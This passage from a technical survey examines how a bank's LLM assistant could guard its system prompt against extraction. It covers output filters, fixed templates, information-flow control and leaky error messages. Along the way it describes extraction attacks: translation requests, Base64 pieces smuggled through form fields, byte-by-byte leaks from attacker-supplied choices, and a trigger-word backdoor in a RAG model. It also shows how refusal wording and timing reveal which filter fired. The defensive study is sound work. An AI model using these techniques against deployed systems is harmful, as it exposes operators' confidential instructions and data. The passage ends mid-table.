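No one appears to have published a repeat of the 5-gram test on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence covers what newer models disclose, but not whether a filter would catch it. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extraction from all 41 models it tested, 86% of the time with simple techniques alone. Only frontier closed models needed more elaborate techniques, which fits poorly with the idea that capability makes extraction easier. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists nine models that revealed a secret in response to a translation request,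 including Kimi K2.6 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Current models can still put a secret into a form that word matching would miss, so Zhang and colleagues were very probably right about filters that compare words. Their conclusion about every possible filter remains a conjecture.

### Chunks of prompts and retrieved documents

Word matching was just as effective against plain copying in more recent tests. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, present a test framework called SPE-LLM. Its filter replaces a reply with a fixed refusal if the reply contains the whole system prompt or any chunk of it longer than a set number of words. They tried all 45 combinations of three kinds of extraction request, five models and three collections of prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the cosine similarity between the reply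 and the prompt, a measure of closeness in meaning, was at least 0.9.

The filter worked well in the best-known kind of case. On Llama-3 with one collection of short prompts, it cut the success rate of step-by-step extraction requests from 99% without a defence to 0.16%. The success rate stayed above 5% in only five of the table's 45 combinations.

All five involved the same collection of 254 short descriptions of roles for a chatbot. In the worst case, again on Llama-3, one type of request still succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 67% without the filter. The filter likely missed these leaks because a short prompt contains few long chunks, so changing a word or two can break every chunk the filter looks for while keeping the meaning close enough to count as a leak.

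Das and colleagues designed their requests to get an exact copy, which is what this filter detects best, so the low success rates may not hold for an attacker who asks for a summary. How much the filter helps also depends on the model. With GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, a defensive instruction in the prompt already cut the extraction success rate to 0%, so the filter could not lower it further. With Gemma-2, success rates stayed between 65% and 75% with the instruction, but the filter lowered them to between 0% and 21%.

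For each model and collection, the paper gives exactly the same success rate for all three kinds of request. This is surprising if the team ran them separately, so the instruction results should be treated with some caution.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, measured copying and paraphrase side by side. Their target was the documents that an application retrieves and adds to the model's input, like the help pages in the bank's assistant. They secretly trained a small model, Gemma-2B-IT, to disclose those documents whenever a request contained a trigger word. One version copied the documents, and another rewrote them in different words. The results on a set of medical questions were:

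| Defence | Copied documents | Paraphrased documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| Instruction not to repeat the context | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| Output filter | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Each figure is the share of attacks that disclosed at least one of the three retrieved documents. Peng and colleagues tested the instruction and the filter separately, so the first row is the baseline for both. The filter reduced copying from 97.0% to zero, but it reduced paraphrased leaks only from 65.4% to 43.0%.

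This filter compared named entities, such as people, places and amounts, instead of counting n-grams, and blocked a reply if the overlap with the source exceeded 95%. That may explain why it stopped some paraphrases, since a rewritten medical document often has to keep its names and numbers. An attacker could still evade it by leaving out a few names or numbers.

Peng and colleagues trained the model to leak, which makes the experiment a hard test for a filter. An ordinary model might paraphrase less readily or less completely. But the attacker never had to adapt to the filter, and more than four in ten paraphrase attempts still got through.

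### Comparing meaning

A filter that should catch paraphrases has to compare what texts mean. One method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings produce similar lists. If u is the embedding of the prompt and v that of the reply, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The filter flags a reply whose similarity to the prompt exceeds a threshold.

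The bank's paraphrase about charges of 40 pounds should score as similar to the original rule, but so might a harmless answer about card fees, because it deals with the same subject. Comparing a reply with the whole prompt could also miss a leak of one rule among dozens. Comparing each sentence with each rule would make single leaks easier to spot, but would also give harmless sentences more chances to resemble a secret rule.

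*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) compared its own method with an embedding filter. The filter reduced leakage considerably, but its embedding model was trained mainly on English text, so it treated a French translation of an English prompt as unrelated to the original and let it through. A multilingual model should do better, as the researchers acknowledge, but it would still measure only approximately what a reply reveals.

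A filter can also show the secret and the reply to a second model and ask whether the reply reveals the secret. Pfister and colleagues used such a judge in their password game. Its instructions include examples of passwords written backwards, turned into numbers or encoded in base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits). A judge can therefore detect a disguised secret that shares no words with the original, if it can decode it.

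In the SaTML contest, the defenders' second model could see the user's latest message as well as the secret and the reply, which helps because the message often explains how the reply is encoded. The model could also rewrite the reply. This seems risky because the model has the secret in its input, and an attacker may be able to plant instructions for it in the reply it is checking. The bank would be safer with a judge model that can return only "yes" or "no" to the application's code.

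It is also much easier for the judge to tell whether a reply leaks a password than whether it leaks a system prompt. The bank does not mind if "I have refunded your fee" reveals that the assistant can refund fees, but "I can refund 40 pounds without approval" reveals a rule that it wants to keep private. The bank would therefore have to list the facts that the judge should protect. It would also have to pay for a second model call on every reply, and customers would have to wait for the check to finish.

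### PromptKeeper's statistical test

PromptKeeper, by Jiang and colleagues, measures how predictable the reply was, word by word, for a model that had the system prompt in its input. It then checks whether that figure is more typical of known leaks or of replies written without the prompt. It does not compare the text of the reply with the text of the prompt.

The method treats this as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the reply carries information about the prompt, and the alternative is that it carries none:

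H₀: I(r; p) > 0

H₁: I(r; p) = 0

Here I(r; p) is the mutual information between the reply and the prompt, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Almost every useful reply depends a little on the prompt, since the developer wrote the prompt to influence replies. Jiang and colleagues therefore use zero mutual information as a reference point, not a goal a working assistant could reach.

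For a reply of n tokens to a question q, the score is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave its own tokens:

M = (1/n) · Σ log Pr(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The model computes these probabilities anyway as it writes. Suppose it gave the four tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms add up to about −2.41, so M is about −0.60. A model that is copying or translating text from its input can usually predict the next token well, so leaks should score closer to zero than freely written replies.

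Before deployment, the developer collects scores for clean and leaking replies. For the clean replies, Jiang and colleagues had the model answer ordinary questions without the system prompt. For the leaking replies, they gave it the system prompt and asked it to repeat the instructions in many languages. They then fitted a normal distribution to each set of scores.

When a new reply arrives, the filter compares the heights of the two curves at its score:

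Λ = g_leak(M) / g_clean(M)

The filter passes a reply if Λ is below a threshold c and otherwise treats it as a leak. The developer chooses c so that a leaking reply passes with a small probability α, which Jiang and colleagues usually set to 0.05.

The paper calls α the false positive rate, which is correct because the test's null hypothesis is that the reply is a leak, so a "false positive" is a leak that the filter lets through. In the terms used for the bank's other filters, α = 0.05 means a target recall of 95%, and it does not determine how many harmless replies the filter flags.

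Suppose, for example, that leaking replies score −0.5 on average and clean ones −1.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A cutoff that misses 5% of leaks lies 1.645 standard deviations below the leaking average, at about −0.83. Λ is about 1.4 at that score, and this value becomes the threshold c.

| Score M | Λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 79 | Leak |
| −0.83 | 1.4 | Cutoff |
| −1.10 | 0.013 | Pass |

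If the curves were accurate, about 3% of clean replies would score above the cutoff and be wrongly flagged. Yang and colleagues found that replies to real tasks vary more than assumed in PromptKeeper, so it flags too many of them and makes the application less usable.

### A new reply in place of a refusal

If the test indicates a leak, PromptKeeper discards the reply and has the model answer the same question again with a dummy prompt, which has about the same length and language as the real one but contains only general chatbot instructions. The new reply cannot reveal the bank's rules because the model no longer has them in its input. PromptKeeper does this instead of sending a refusal because a visible block could confirm an attacker's guess.

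But the dummy prompt also lacks the bank's restrictions, so the model has no rule against giving investment advice when a flagged message asks for it. The bank would have to include such restrictions in the dummy prompt, if it doesn't mind outsiders learning them, or enforce them with a separate filter.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two open models with 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. They used 16 direct extraction requests, six of which asked for a translation. They also tried an attack in which a program reconstructs the prompt from 64 replies to ordinary questions, such as what the assistant can do. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how close the attacker came to the true prompt in meaning, on a scale from −100 to 100:

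| Defence | Direct requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Embedding filter | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The bottom row is the floor, where the model has nothing to leak. PromptKeeper reached it for direct requests. For ordinary questions, it closed about three-quarters of the gap between the undefended model and the floor, but only about 60% on Mistral-7B, the other model. Ordinary replies evidently still reveal some information about the prompt, as one would expect from an assistant that follows its instructions. Jiang and colleagues accept that perfect secrecy would require keeping the prompt from the model altogether.

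PromptKeeper had mixed results in an independent test by Yang and colleagues, who ran it against the attacks in LeakBench. A judging model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how much it revealed. The average was about 2.5 on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B but 5.85 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four defences that only change the prompt's wording did slightly better, at 5.63.

This is the same version of Llama on which Jiang and colleagues had matched the floor. LeakBench has a wider range of attacks, which may produce leaks unlike the examples Jiang and colleagues used to fit their curve. In any case, a bank would need to test the filter on its own model and prompt before relying on the 95% target.

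PromptKeeper also needs probabilities that many developers cannot get. A bank that runs an open model on its own servers has them, but one that rents a model through a provider's interface may see only some of them. Jiang and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely choices at each position, and only for text the model had just generated. Fitting the curves also requires scoring replies that the model wrote without the prompt.

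They suggest estimating the probabilities with a second, smaller model, but they leave that to future work. Changing prompts are also a problem, because each version needs its own pair of curves. The bank could prepare curves in advance for a few fixed prompts, but not for every combination of help pages that a search might add to the input.

### Checking a reply while the customer reads it

Many applications stream their replies, displaying each word as soon as the model produces it. This makes a chatbot feel faster, but an output filter then has to work on incomplete replies. The application can stop a stream partway through, but by then the user may have read the text already displayed.

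A 5-gram filter can stop any complete match from reaching the customer if the application always holds back the latest four words. The application can then check each run of five words before releasing the first, and the delay is barely noticeable. Without the delay, the customer reads "waive card fees up" before the word "to" completes the first match. A filter that looks for 20-word chunks has to hold back 19 words.

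Filters that compare meaning are harder to combine with streaming. An embedding filter or a judge needs at least a complete sentence, and sometimes more. For example, "The limit is 40 pounds" could refer to a contactless card until the next sentence mentions fee waivers. An encoded secret may look like random letters until enough of it has arrived for the judge to recognise the encoding.

Jiang and colleagues say that PromptKeeper can handle streaming by repeating its test as the reply grows, with a slightly stricter threshold. As soon as the test indicates a leak, the application swaps the real prompt for the dummy prompt, and the model continues the same reply. Each check takes only a little arithmetic and no extra run of the model.

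They argue for this design but report no experiment on it. Their experimental curves came from complete replies, whereas early checks would have to rely on a handful of tokens, whose average probability can vary widely. The customer would also keep whatever the application had displayed before the switch, which could include the whole rule if it were as short as the bank's.

A support assistant usually writes only a few sentences at a time, so the bank can wait for the complete reply and check it before displaying it, which causes a short pause. Streaming is more valuable for applications that produce long documents, and their developers have to choose how much text to hold back.

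## Restricting replies to fixed templates and checked fields

The filters described so far judge text that the model wrote freely. In a stricter design, the model picks the customer's intent (the kind of task they want done) from a fixed list and fills in the details. The customer sees only sentences that the developer wrote in advance.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) compares the model in this design to a "switch" statement, which picks one branch of a program from a list. Its example is a customer-service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point them to the right settings page. An action can also contain blanks for the model to fill.

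Suppose a customer of the bank complains about a $35 overdraft fee. The model outputs the intent "refund a fee", the fee's reference number and the amount. Ordinary code checks the yearly limit, makes the refund and displays "We have refunded $35 to your account." If a message matches no intent, the code displays a general help message, so a direct demand for the system prompt, in any language, produces only that message.

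Rasa sells a system of this kind, called CALM. According to Rasa's *command generator* documentation, the model issues commands from a built-in set, such as starting a task, cancelling it or filling in a value. Rasa's *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM* says users see only human-written replies by default. Developers can let a model rephrase those replies or answer from retrieved documents, but users then see generated text, which needs an output filter.

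Templates stop the model from putting the prompt into a chat reply, whether copied, translated or paraphrased. However, a customer with an unusual question gets only the help message. If the system prompt is still in the model's input, it could also leak through the form fields, tool arguments, search boxes and records that the model still writes to.

### A prompt recovered through a form field

*Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* (13 January 2026), by the security firm Praetorian, describes how such a design failed. Praetorian tested an assistant that helped administrators add users, search for devices and change settings. The assistant filled in the relevant form and displayed a fixed message asking the user to check the details before clicking "Add".

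The testers asked the assistant to add a user whose e-mail address was an encoded copy of the start of its instructions. The request matched a permitted intent, so the assistant filled in the form. The chat showed the usual message, but the e-mail field contained a Base64 string that decoded to what looked like the opening of a system prompt. The field cut off its contents at about 100 characters, so the testers asked for one piece after another until they had, by their account, the whole prompt. The device search field leaked in the same way.

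This account comes only from Praetorian, which sells security testing. Its post doesn't name the client or the model, or say whether the client confirmed the recovered text. Models can make mistakes when they count characters or encode text, so some pieces may have been wrong. The attack is still plausible, because users had to see the form to check it.

Praetorian concludes that any field, log, database entry or file the model can write to could leak data. This is true only if the attacker can read the text or see its effects. A note in the bank's internal log is no use to a customer who cannot open the log. But if the model writes a refund description that appears on the customer's statement, the description can leak the prompt.

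### How much a field can carry

The size of a leak depends on how many different values a field can take. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, uses the standard formula for a channel without noise:

bits per use = log₂ M

Here M is the number of outputs that the receiver can tell apart. A Base64 character has 64 possible values and carries six bits, so a field of 100 such characters carries 600 bits, or 75 bytes. Extracting a system prompt of 2,000 bytes, a little over 300 English words, therefore takes 27 requests (2,000/75, rounded up). If the field accepts only eight values, it carries three bits, and extracting the same prompt of 16,000 bits takes 5,334 requests.

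| Field | Possible values | Bits per request | Requests for 2,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Base64 characters | 64¹⁰⁰ | 600 | 27 |
| Refund from $0.00 to $75.00 | 7,501 | 12.9 | 1,243 |
| One of eight listed reasons | 8 | 3 | 5,334 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 16,000 |

Praetorian's pieces were larger than the first row assumes. The string in its post has 136 Base64 characters and decodes to 100 characters of text, so 20 requests of that size would be enough.

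If a form has several fields, the bits they carry add up. The choice of intent and a visible rejection also carry information. With eight permitted values and an error message, the attacker can tell nine outcomes apart, which cuts the number of requests needed from 5,334 to 5,048.

Metere's limit for tool calls is log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call, where D is the set of permitted capabilities and the extra 1 stands for a refusal. This counts only the kind of call, not what the model writes in its arguments. In Praetorian's case, adding a user was a permitted action, so the formula would have given a limit of a few bits per request, although the e-mail field carried 100 bytes.

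The request counts assume a model that follows the attacker's coding scheme without errors, so a real attack through a small field would probably take longer. But an attacker who wants only a 200-byte summary needs just 534 requests through the eight-value field. If the attacker knows that the bank's fee limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, three requests are enough to find it, because three choices from eight values give 512 combinations. Small fields therefore protect the wording of a long prompt much better than they protect single facts. How well they protect the wording also depends on how many requests the bank allows.

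### Checking the format

Praetorian recommends that an e-mail field accept only valid e-mail addresses. This check would barely inconvenience honest users, and it would have blocked the string in Praetorian's post because that string has no @ sign.

But a valid email address can still carry prompt text. Mail standards allow up to 64 characters before the @ sign, including every character that Base64 uses. Each request can therefore carry 48 bytes, and the 2,000-byte prompt needs 42 requests instead of 27. Praetorian also suggests rejecting encoded text in search fields, but an attacker doesn't have to encode the text. The address "fees.waived.up.to.75@example.com" is valid and reveals the bank's limit in one request.

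### Lists of permitted values

A list of allowed values leaves much less room for leaked prompt text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence for LLM agents, builds its lists by recording which values each tool received for each argument in earlier harmless runs. It lists only values from a small or slowly changing pool, such as recipients, accounts and product identifiers. It leaves out message bodies and web addresses because they change with every call.

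The bank could likewise offer eight reasons for disputing a payment and accept only the customer's own account numbers. It cannot list in advance every new e-mail address or every description of what went wrong in a shop. For those fields, the customer could type directly into the form without involving the model. This stops the prompt from leaking through those fields but makes the assistant less helpful, since part of its job was to save customers from filling in forms.

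Having an employee approve unlisted values would be slow, and *APPA* (2026) warns that people grow tired of approving requests.

### Checking where a value came from

The bank could instead accept a value only if it occurs in the customer's own message. This check allows a new e-mail address that the customer typed but blocks an encoded piece of the prompt, because the attacker cannot type text that they don't yet know.

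An attacker can still supply the values the model chooses from. A message can list 256 invented names and ask the model to pick one according to the next character of its prompt, so each reply reveals one byte. The reply passes the check because every name appears in the message, and extracting a 2,000-byte prompt takes 2,000 requests.

This rule also blocks many legitimate requests. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data for models that use tools, labels each argument with its source. The permitted sources include the system's starting state, earlier tool results, earlier user messages and values the model creates. If a customer writes "refund yesterday's fee", the message doesn't contain the date or the $35 amount, which comes from the fee-lookup tool.

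The bank could extend the check to earlier messages and tool results, but then a value may pass just because the same string appears somewhere. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) presents AuthorityFlow, which deals with this by tracing each value to the facts needed to derive it, and those facts to particular passages in the sources.

If the bank uses a second model to check values, that model needs the source in its input. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests models as judges of tool arguments and reports their AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one. When the source was left out of the text given to the judges, four models scored between 40% and 49%, no better than guessing. With the source included, all four scored above 98%. The test covered correct and incorrect arguments, not leaks.

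### Keeping the prompt away from the model that fills fields

Besides using these checks to limit what the model writes, the bank can limit what the model reads. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for LLM agents, gives the example of an agent that has read 64 bytes of private data and sends two 50-byte requests. Although the requests total 100 bytes, the agent has leaked at most 64 because it cannot reveal more than it has read.

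A small field only slows down extraction, but a component that fills in forms cannot leak a system prompt it never received, no matter how many requests an attacker sends. The bank could give this component only the customer's message, the list of intents and the names of the fields, and keep the $75 limit in the refund tool's code.

The component has to read the intents and field names, so these can still leak. It also cannot make decisions that depend on the hidden rules, such as whether a long-standing customer deserves an exception. Code can make some of those decisions. For the rest, the bank needs another model that reads the rules, and the bank has to restrict that model's output as well.

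*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind for classified files. The main model never sees their contents. A separate, trusted model can read them and returns a sealed answer, which the main model can pass on but not read. Only the human user can see the answer. The bank could not give its user the same access, because the user may be the attacker.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the user's message instead of the secret. In their example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the application deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply from the results. This also removes the customer's manipulative instructions, unless the query has a free-text field that can contain them. The drawback is that the reply cannot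 address anything the query left out.

### Tests of information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data to record who may read it and how far to trust it. Ordinary code checks the labels before an agent acts. Several teams have tested such systems since 2025, but none of the tests below covers a user extracting a system prompt through a form field.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rank output types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no values below lists and lists below free text. A rule can then allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text. The team left restricted output types out of its experiments because most tasks in its benchmark did not need them.

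The rest of their system, FIDES, stopped every attack once the team had excluded misjudged cases. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues assume that users are trustworthy and system prompts are public, which is the opposite of the bank's situation. They also note that an observer may still learn a little from the order of an agent's tool calls.

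*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested restricted types. One model read untrusted text and could pass a second model only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list. The second model chose the actions.

| Task | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: restricted | Attacks succeeding: undefended | Attacks succeeding: restricted |
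|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce performance where a few fields could hold all the relevant information, such as the times when someone could meet. It reduced performance a lot for bug reports, where the wording helps to find the fault. It would probably work better for refunding a fee, which is more like scheduling a meeting, than for investigating a complaint, which is more like fixing a bug.

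The attacks came from third-party text such as product reviews, and the defence works because a number cannot carry instructions to the second model. However, an integer with no upper limit can encode a whole system prompt as digits, so to prevent extraction the bank would also have to set a maximum for every number.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied leaks through shared documents, which are closer to Praetorian's case. An outsider asked a personal assistant to fill in its part of a shared page, and the assistant wrote private information there without treating the task as a request for it. Their defence, FlowSeal, checks every attempt to write or share. A separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and never sees the outsider's conversation.

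FlowSeal cut leakage in this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across the tests, it completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. It protects a person's records, and Shim and colleagues did not test it against prompt injection. The bank could put a similar check on each field, using the same list of protected facts that a judge would use to check its chat replies.

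Another of their attacks extracted private details from an assistant without having it write them. The outsider asked it to clean up a page that mixed real details with invented ones, and the entries it refused to delete were the real ones.

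## What error messages and refusals reveal

The fact that an application refused a request can itself leak information, as on the shared page. More often, the leak is in the wording of the refusal or error message, because an explanation of what went wrong usually describes part of how the application works.

Programmers knew about this problem long before LLMs. The standard description is *CWE-209*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It covers error messages that include sensitive information about a program's environment, users or data. For example, a failed SQL injection may produce an error that displays the malformed database query, which helps the attacker write a second attempt that works.

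MITRE distinguishes between error messages that a program's own code constructs and those that come from its environment, such as the language interpreter, whose wording the programmer doesn't directly control. The bank's assistant relies on a rented model, a hosted filter and several tools, so many of its error messages come from other companies' software. The model generates the assistant's refusals, and their wording may differ each time.

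### Crashes in the application's own code

When a program cannot continue, it raises an exception, often with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and usually includes file names and line numbers. If the bank's website displays the trace, an attacker may learn which software the assistant is built on and where the refund rules are. The worst case is an error handler that prints the whole failed request to the model, because every such request contains the system prompt.

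OWASP's *Testing for Improper Error Handling* advises testers to provoke errors with input that a program does not expect, such as a stray closing bracket or a long text where only a few characters belong. A web form can reject most of this input. In the bank's assistant, however, the model fills in the tools' arguments. If a customer asks for a refund of a fee from 31 February and the model passes that date on, the date reaches code that no web form exposed.

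### Errors from the model provider

The company that hosts the model writes its error messages for the developers who pay to use it. Users see these messages only if the application passes them on.

*Errors (status codes and description)*, from the model provider Cohere, includes a sample error for an overlong prompt that gives both the limit, 4,081 tokens, and the number received, 4,292. Suppose a bank showed this error to a customer whose first message was 3,400 tokens long. The other 892 tokens must be hidden text, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions and any retrieved help pages. By sending messages of the same length on different subjects, the customer could also learn which subjects make the application retrieve more pages.

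Humanloop, which offered developers one interface to many model providers, documented a similar error that repeats the provider's wording. The error includes the limit of 4,097 tokens and separate counts of the tokens in the messages and those requested for the reply. Current models accept far longer inputs than the older models with limits this small, so an attacker would need an enormous message to cause this error, and the bank can prevent that by limiting message length.

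Errors can also identify the provider or the model. Anthropic returns the non-standard status code 529 when its API is overloaded, so an application that passes the code on to users gives them a clue to its provider, even when no one is attacking it. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* includes a sample response in which the only text is "Blocked due to policy violation." But other fields in the same response identify the model as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Although the model's name is not very secret, an attacker who knows it can practise on the same model without being seen by the application's operator.

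### Errors from content filters

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models, has a built-in filter for harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt returns status code 400 (bad request), while a blocked reply returns 200 (success) and gives "content_filter" as the reason the reply ended. Anyone who sees these fields can tell whether the filter blocked the prompt or the reply.

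Developers can also turn on annotations. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes annotations that rate the severity of four kinds of harmful content as safe, low, medium or high. Separate true-or-false fields record whether the service detected a prompt attack and whether it blocked the message. An attacker who could see the annotations could reword a message and see its severity fall from medium, which the filter in Microsoft's example blocks, to low, which it allows. The field for prompt attacks is more relevant to extraction but gives an attacker less guidance, because it has only two values.

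The names developers give their filters can reveal more than the scores. In *content filter*, a page of posts on Microsoft's community forum, a developer testing a custom list of forbidden words received an error that included the list's name, "ChineseBlockList". WSO2, which sells software for managing interfaces between programs, gives an example in which Amazon's content filter blocks a request. With the setting "Show Guardrail Assessment" switched on, the error names the forbidden topic, "Illegal Sports", and shows that the request triggered the block.

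AWS's *GuardrailTopic* documentation lists the topic's name as a required field, so a bank using the guardrail has to remove the name before responding to a customer. If the bank named a topic "Elm Street branch closure" and left the name in the error, anyone who triggered the error would learn about the closure.

### Tool errors that the model reads

When a tool call fails, an application can pass the error to the model so that the model can correct the call. Suppose the model requests a refund without giving a reason, and the tool returns an error that lists five valid codes for the missing field "goodwill_code". The customer doesn't see the error, but it is now part of the model's input. If the customer asks what went wrong, the model's answer may include codes that were never in the system prompt.

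Assistants often describe their tools when asked. Akamai asked some of the assistants in its study to list their tools, and half of the replies it reviewed contained a list or something like one. Some of those lists may have been inaccurate, but an error message puts the correct tool names in the model's context.

A tool error can also carry an attacker's instructions into the model's input if it quotes text that an outsider wrote, such as the reference on a payment. Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter scans tool responses for such instructions. The filter doesn't help with "goodwill_code", which is accurate information about the bank's own system and contains no instruction.

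### Refusals in the model's own words

A model that declines a request often explains why. It might say that an $80 refund exceeds its $75 limit, or that it can't discuss a branch because closures are confidential until the bank announces them. In Akamai's study, assistants that described their limits often named categories such as internal systems, unauthorised actions and legal or financial advice.

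Yang and colleagues found proprietary rules against jailbreaks and prompt injection in 0.8% of the applications that leaked, which would be eight or nine, mostly on one platform. They warn that such rules reveal the conditions under which the model refuses. If the model quotes the rule it is applying, each refusal reveals one of those conditions.

### Which layer objected

A message that reveals no rule can still show which part of the application rejected the request, if each part uses different wording. On Microsoft's support forum, Yoshioka (2025) asked about an Azure model that kept replying "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" with the content filters disabled. A moderator answered that the refusal probably came from the model itself, a diagnosis an attacker can also make.

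Knowing what stopped a request helps the attacker choose what to try next. If the input filter blocked the message, the attacker can disguise the request, and if the model refused, a different pretext may work. A block by the output filter is more encouraging, because it suggests that the model has already written something secret and that the attacker only needs to get it in a form the filter will miss.

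Fixed messages can still reveal information. The assistant that Praetorian tested showed only fixed messages in its chat, but one message meant that a request had matched a permitted task and another meant that it had not. OWASP's *Improper Error Handling* describes the same problem on ordinary websites. A site that responds "file not found" for a missing file and "access denied" for a forbidden one confirms that the forbidden file exists.

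### How common these leaks are

Most of these examples come from manuals and support forums, which show what an error can contain but not how many applications display it to users. Neither Akamai nor Yang and colleagues give a rate for leaks through errors, because Akamai counted answers to direct questions and Yang and colleagues counted leaked prompts. MITRE rates the likelihood that attackers will exploit CWE-209 as high, but that rating applies to software in general.

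The bank can test its own assistant. MITRE suggests sending many varied inputs and deliberately causing rare faults, for example by interrupting a transaction or cutting a network connection. Automated tools can find some stack traces and file paths, but they generally cannot detect violations of business rules, so someone who knows what the bank wants to hide would have to read the messages.

### Established advice and what a model changes

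MITRE recommends that error messages contain only the details their intended audience needs and not reveal how the program detected the problem. Any further detail belongs in a log. Similarly, OWASP wants error messages to be meaningful to users and help maintainers diagnose the problem, without giving attackers anything useful.

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks to web applications includes "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in this category, including CWE-209 and "failing open", in which a security check breaks and the program continues as if the check had passed. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarises the remedy as cleaning up error output and making systems "fail closed", so that protection stays in place when something breaks.

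This advice is harder to follow when a model writes the message. OWASP recommends a written policy for each type of error and a code review to check that programmers follow it. Reviewers can read every message in the code, but they can't read refusals the model hasn't generated yet. The bank can instruct the model not to give reasons, but an attacker can overcome that instruction as easily as any other in the prompt.

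A tool's programmer may think of an error message as internal, but once a model has read it, anyone who can talk to the model may be able to get it.

### Building the bank's error handling

The bank should first catch every error at the gateway, before anything leaves its servers. OWASP's *C10* (2018) recommends managing exceptions in one central place. The gateway should write a new response instead of deleting risky fields from the old one, because a provider may later add a risky field that the deletion rules don't cover. The gateway also cannot rely on status codes alone. Anthropic notes that an error can occur during a streamed reply after the interface has returned code 200.

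The gateway then logs the details under a reference number and shows the customer only that number. OWASP's *7.4.1 A generic message is shown when an unexpected error occurs* suggests a unique identifier so that support staff can investigate. The number should be random. Consecutive numbers would reveal how many errors the bank has, and a prefix for each filter would reveal which one fired. MITRE warns that attackers may see the logs and says that passwords should never be in them. The bank can log the version number of the system prompt instead of its text.

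Next, ordinary code chooses one of a few fixed messages for the customer. When the model itself refuses, the bank can have it return a separate value, such as "declined", which the code replaces with fixed text. The model may still write a refusal as a normal reply, so the output filter has to check for explanations that reveal a protected fact.

Tool errors need cleaning before the model reads them. The application can reduce them to short codes such as "invalid amount" or "try again later", but this makes it harder for the model to correct its calls. As a workable compromise, errors can include field names from the tool description, which the model has already read, but no new names or values.

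The application also has to refuse when one of its checks fails. OWASP's *Handle all Errors and Exceptions* advises denying access by default when a security control has an error. Hosted filters may not do this. If Microsoft's filter is down or takes too long, the request completes without it, and the developer has to check the "content_filter_results" field for an error.

When the developer on Microsoft's forum tested the blocklist, it blocked prompts, but a reply came back unfiltered in what otherwise looked like a normal success. The error was in a field with a slightly different name, "content_filter_result", and the documented field was empty. A program that checked only the documented field would have displayed the reply. The bank should therefore require proof that every check ran and passed, rather than treat the absence of an error as a pass.

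If the filter fails closed, an outage of the filter also stops the assistant, so the bank needs a fallback, such as sending customers to its staff. Failing open would give attackers a reason to overload the filter or send messages that it cannot check in time. WSO2 has a "Passthrough On Error" setting, which is off in its example.

To make refusals look more alike, the bank should also return the same status code to the customer whether it blocked the question or the answer, whatever it records internally. Response times are harder to even out. If the input filter takes 0.1 seconds and the model takes 3 seconds, an almost instant refusal must have come from the input filter.

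A random delay offers little protection, because an attacker can repeat the request and take the average. If the delay has a standard deviation of σ seconds, the uncertainty in the average of n attempts is

σ / √n.

With σ = 2 and 100 attempts, the uncertainty is 0.2 seconds, far less than the three-second gap. Sending every refusal exactly five seconds after the request would work better, as long as the checks finish within that time. But honest customers would also have to wait, so this is worth doing only after the bank has made the wording and status codes the same.

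### Six errors before and after

The table applies this design to six invented errors in the bank's assistant. Each replacement would also include a reference number.

| Event | Original message | What an attacker learns | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
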